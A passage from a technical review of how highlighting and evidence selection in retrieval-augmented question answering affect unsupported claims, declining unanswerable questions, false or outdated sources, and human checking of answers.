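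Evidence selection seems to transfer to law and finance, based on CURATOR's results on contracts and financial reports, but Dasgupta and colleagues scored only the choice of evidence in that test, not the answers.

*CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a benchmark based on Canadian case law, could be used to measure how highlighting affects answers. It splits each answer into claims and calculates the share that the documents support, but does not check whether the answer states the law correctly. It does this once with text from the right documents and once with whatever the search returns, and the difference shows the effect of retrieval. Repeating the first condition with key spans marked would show whether highlighting reduces unsupported claims when the model already has the right documents.

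Some financial systems combine evidence selection with other steps that could also reduce unsupported claims, which makes the effect of selection harder to isolate. In *Hierarchical Retrieval with Evidence Curation for Open-Domain Financial Question Answering* (2025), a language model filters out irrelevant passages, judges whether the rest are sufficient and, if necessary, writes a new search query. *FinGround* checks each claim after the model has answered and rewrites the unsupported ones.

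Technical manuals probably combine several of these difficulties. An instruction may apply to only one version of a product, and a warning may come several steps before the action it concerns. Recski and colleagues' comparison of selectors on language-processing papers is the closest of these studies to technical documentation, but it included no answering model and so could not measure the rate of unsupported claims.

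## When the highlight is wrong, the evidence is missing or the source is false

Highlighting makes some answers worse. Li and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B's answers with and without HiLight's marks on 1,000 randomly chosen HotpotQA questions. The marks corrected 63 wrong answers but made 20 right answers wrong. On the shopping task, the marks turned 168 misses into successes and 28 successes into misses.

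### Wrong spans

A misplaced highlight can draw the answering model towards a distractor. In the question about the population of the city where Kirton End is located, highlighting the village with 341 residents would point the model to the wrong number.

Li and colleagues attribute 16.5% of HotpotQA failures to misleading marks. In another 33.8%, the selector marked relevant evidence but the model still reasoned incorrectly. These percentages cannot be shares of the 20 spoiled answers, because 3.3 and 6.8 are not whole numbers of answers. Li and colleagues do not say which failures they counted or what caused the other half. If the figures are roughly right, a perfect selector would prevent fewer of these failures than perfect reasoning would.

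Some of the 20 spoiled answers may also be due to chance, since almost any change to a prompt alters a few answers. Accuracy fell when Li and colleagues marked random text, which is better evidence that misplaced marks do harm.

A model can also ignore or contradict a fact after tagging it. Nguyen and colleagues had Gemini-1.5-Flash answer two sets of questions about short passages, then used Gemini-2.5-Flash to flag answers that contradicted the passage or ignored crucial information. On SpartQA, it flagged 80% of answers without tags and 74% with them, compared with 14.5% and 14.0% on Break. Gemini-2.5-Flash may have been too strict on SpartQA, but tags did not remove most of the errors on either set.

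Some kinds of questions make a wrong highlight more likely. In *Say Less, Mean More*, Riaz, Riloff and Surdeanu (2025) tested a selector that picks sentences resembling the question, then looks for others that cover any unmatched question words. It had trouble with ambiguous questions, arithmetic and negation. One example is the question of which human activities have a positive effect on the natural environment. Most of the retrieved passages describe harm, so a sentence can match nearly every word of the question and still support the opposite answer.

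These mistakes did little harm. Riaz and colleagues marked sentences for five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. On PopQA, three of the models did slightly worse with marks, each by less than 1% of its score. Across all three datasets, the largest loss was 1.1% and the largest gain was 19.7%, for Alpaca-7B on claims about public health. Deleting the unmarked text was much riskier, and on the same health claims the three models tested scored 7 to 14 points lower than with marking.

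### Evidence the selector misses

HiLight's selector finds less of the evidence as the context gets longer. The table gives Li and colleagues' full results for 300 HotpotQA questions with added distractors, where the selector was allowed to choose four sentences.

| Context length | Supporting sentences found | Evidence from both passages | From only one | From neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 75.5% | 59.3% | 39.4% | 1.3% |
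| 16,000 tokens | 73.9% | 57.7% | 41.0% | 1.3% |
| 32,000 tokens | 68.9% | 50.7% | 43.6% | 5.7% |

The selector rarely missed everything, but it often found only half of a two-step chain. This is mostly a matter of multiplying probabilities. If *a* and *b* are the chances of finding evidence from each passage, then

*a* + *b* = P(at least one) + P(both).

At 8,000 tokens, the sum is 98.7% + 59.3% = 158%, an average of 79% per passage. If both passages were equally easy to find, and finding one did not affect the chance of finding the other, the selector would find both 0.79 × 0.79 = 62% of the time. At 32,000 tokens, the average is 72.5%, which gives 53%. The measured rates are only slightly lower.

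The small remaining difference may arise because one passage is usually easier to find. The question mentions Kirton End, and so does the sentence that places it in the Boston district, but the sentence with Boston's population does not. Chances of 97% and 61%, for example, also average 79%, but their product is 59%, which matches the measured rate.

Unfamiliar documents can be a bigger problem for a selector than long ones. *Learning What Matters* (2026) trained a selector to keep 10% of a research paper. The selector found 87% of the annotated evidence in the papers it had trained on but only 16% in new ones. Its training labels covered 306 documents, so more data might help. Developers should still test a selector on documents it has not seen, ideally from the collection where they plan to use it.

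A model can answer correctly even when the selector has missed the evidence. *SELD* (2026) examined shortened texts that left the model's answer unchanged and found that those made by deleting individual words almost never kept 90% or more of the annotated support. The model may have answered from memory or from the fragments that remained. A reader who checks such an answer against the shortened text may find no support for it, even if it is true.

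Text extracted for one question is also a poor basis for answering follow-up questions. *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (2026) found that, on average, such text helped with later questions about as much as text left by random deletion. It helped mainly when the later questions depended on the same evidence.

The same work suggests catching missing evidence by asking a model whether the passage contains the information needed to answer the question. When the researchers ranked questions by this check, those with damaged evidence came first. A system could go back to the full text for those questions.

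### Questions the context cannot answer

HiLight always uses its full budget, whether the best token has a probability of 0.95 or 0.06. SelfElicit's threshold is relative, so scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 produce the same marks as scores of 8, 5 and 2.

Suppose a user asks when Willie Nelson recorded "On the Road Again", and the only date in the context is November 1980, when the song topped the country chart. A selector that has to choose something will probably mark that date. The tags look the same as they would around a real answer, so the model may give the chart date as the recording date. Li and colleagues warn that a highlight is not a confidence estimate.

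Their SQuAD 2.0 experiment could have measured this problem, because some of its questions have no answer in the text. But they report only a combined score for all questions, so the overall gain could hide an increase in invented answers to the unanswerable ones. Their published prompt also requires a short answer phrase and does not mention declining to answer. Lv and colleagues could not measure the problem in their question-answering tests of COFT either, because they kept only questions for which the search had found a relevant document.

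Research on retrieval without highlighting gives some idea of the risk. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, whether or not that answer is true. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. A selector that marked only the first sentence would make the answer look settled and draw attention away from the train journey, which shows that Ali lives in the French Paris.

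Joren and colleagues found that models declined fewer questions when given retrieved text, with the share falling from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Part of this drop is desirable, since the text answered some of the questions. But when the text was insufficient, the models still gave many wrong answers.

Newer results are more favourable to retrieval. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, asked 27 models 300 questions about features added to the video game *Minecraft* after the date of the retrieved pages. The models correctly responded that they lacked the answer 17.1% of the time without retrieval and 56.4% with it. This may be consistent with the findings of Joren and colleagues, whose percentages seem to include questions the text could answer.

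More elaborate searching made the models less likely to decline unanswerable questions. When they could request up to two further searches, the rate of declining fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions barely changed. Rewriting the query and reranking the results lowered the rate for all 12 models tested. In one case, gpt-oss-120b correctly declined a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after more searching it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. Thakur and colleagues did not test highlighting, but highlighting the Magma Cube passage could plausibly also lead a model to answer from it instead of declining.

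Larger and newer models were not reliably better at declining to answer unanswerable questions, although larger ones answered more of the answerable ones correctly. Highlighting may therefore still carry this risk for strong models, even though they gain little from it.

Training a model to decline unanswerable questions can also make it decline answerable ones. Trust-Align 3B, a model trained this way, declined to answer 89.3% of the unanswerable *Minecraft* questions, compared with 35.7% for its base model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model learned to decline and explain what was missing while still doing well on answerable questions. But when Thakur and colleagues tested that model, it also attempted fewer answerable questions than its base model.

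Joren and colleagues instead leave the model unchanged and decide afterwards whether to show its answer. They combine the model's own confidence with a second model's judgement of whether the context is sufficient, and withhold answers that look likely to be wrong. Among the answers shown, the share that were correct rose by 2–10%. They still showed some answers based on insufficient context, because models got 35–62% of those questions right.

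A selector that can choose nothing, such as Provence from Chirkova and colleagues, is a more direct remedy for highlighting. Li and colleagues leave adaptive budgets for HiLight to future work. The answering model would also need to be instructed that an absence of highlights may mean there is no evidence, and that it may decline to answer.

### False and outdated sources

In May 2024, a search engine showed users advice to add glue to pizza sauce. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) points out that the advice was faithful to a retrieved source, a joke in a forum thread. A selector that picks text answering the question would probably have highlighted the joke. In such a case, highlighting can reduce unsupported statements while making a false statement more likely.

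Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested whether models notice a false passage. For example, one edit changed the name of a song's singer from Tami Lynn to "Anne Archer". Setiawan gave three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters each altered passage along with four others that did not contain the answer, and told the models to decline if the context was insufficient.

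With only irrelevant passages, the models answered at most 1% of questions. With the false passage added, they answered 41.6% on average. Of these answers, 63% repeated the planted error and only 3% were correct. The models are instructed to judge whether there is enough information, and a fluent false passage seems to provide it. Asking them to reason first lowered the answer rate only to 37.8%.

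A selector would probably choose the false passage too, since nothing else in the context answers the question. Setiawan did not test highlighting, so it is unknown how much it would add to the already high error rate.

Pham Van and Tran come closer to measuring the effect of emphasis. They tested AdaCAD, which compares a model's output probabilities with and without the context, then shifts the output further toward the context. The shift is larger when the two sets of probabilities differ more. With correct context, AdaCAD raised Llama-3.1-8B's score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) from 55.7 to 66.8.

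When the context was false, AdaCAD raised the share of wrong answers from 19.9% to 69.7% on 267 questions that the model could answer correctly by itself. Right answers stayed at 11–13%, so AdaCAD mainly turned refusals into errors. It amplifies the whole context by adjusting output probabilities, so marks around a few sentences may have a much weaker effect. Highlighting still carries a similar risk, because neither method checks whether the text is true.

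Whether emphasis is worthwhile therefore depends on how reliable the documents are. If π is the share of questions for which the context is right, the expected score of a fixed method is

score = π × (score with right context) + (1 − π) × (score with wrong context).

Suppose highlighting adds 5 points when the context is right and subtracts 20 when it is wrong. The gains and losses then cancel out when the context is right 80% of the time (π = 20/25). A system that searches a firm's carefully checked manuals may be well above that level, but one that searches the open web may not be.

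One remedy is to compare the passages with what the model learned in training. In Setiawan's version, the model answers once with the passages and once without them, and the system declines to answer if the two conflict. This reduced answers based on the false passage to 13.3%. But when all the passages were good, the share of questions answered fell from 79.3% to 33.4%, and the system rejected about half of the answers that had been correct.

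Pham Van and Tran have the model write down what it knows before it answers. When the context was false, this raised accuracy on questions the model could answer without context from 8.2% to 67.0% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and from 12.0% to 32.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. It did not help when the model lacked the knowledge, which is often the reason for using retrieval.

*ConflictScore* (2026) compares documents and flags a claim if at least one supports it and at least one contradicts it. A selector could likewise mark both the supporting and the contradicting statements, so that it does not emphasise only one side. Document order also matters. In *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025), models often used the context more when true statements came before false ones. They relied less on an entirely false context, but still followed it to some extent.

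An outdated document is harder to detect because it may have been correct when it was written. The *Minecraft* pages from March 2025 list leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour, but the game later added copper. When asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, Qwen3-32B answered that the item was not recognised and would provide no protection. Highlighting the old list could encourage this mistake. Including the page's date next to the highlighted text might help, although Thakur and colleagues did not test whether telling models that newer items may exist changes their answers.

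### How highlights affect people checking answers

Developers can also show users the highlights to help them check an answer. Li and colleagues present visible highlights as a way to audit a model, but warn that wrong or biased highlights could mislead people.

Nguyen and colleagues tested how highlighting affects people's judgement of answers from Highlighted Chain of Thought, in which a model tags key facts in the question and again where it uses them in its answer. They gave 63 students ten answers each to maths or reading questions. Some students saw the tagged facts in colour, and others saw the same answers without colour. Students had up to two minutes per answer to decide whether it was right. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong.

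| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers judged correctly | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Highlights made the students about a quarter faster, but also more willing to accept an answer. They accepted 45% of wrong answers with highlights and 28% without. The colours show that an answer uses facts from the question, which can make the answer look well founded even if its reasoning is wrong.

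The 17.4-point loss on wrong answers is less likely to be due to chance than the 5.7-point gain on right ones. Students' scores varied widely and each group probably had only about 30 students, so the gain could easily be chance.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still improve people's judgements overall, because models are usually right. If the measured averages hold, this is true when more than about 75% of the answers are right:

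5.7 × (share right) > 17.4 × (share wrong).

If 90% of answers were correct, highlights would raise the share of answers that people judge correctly by about 3 percentage points. But people usually check answers to catch mistakes. Among 1,000 answers with 100 mistakes, they would miss about 45 with highlights and 28 without.
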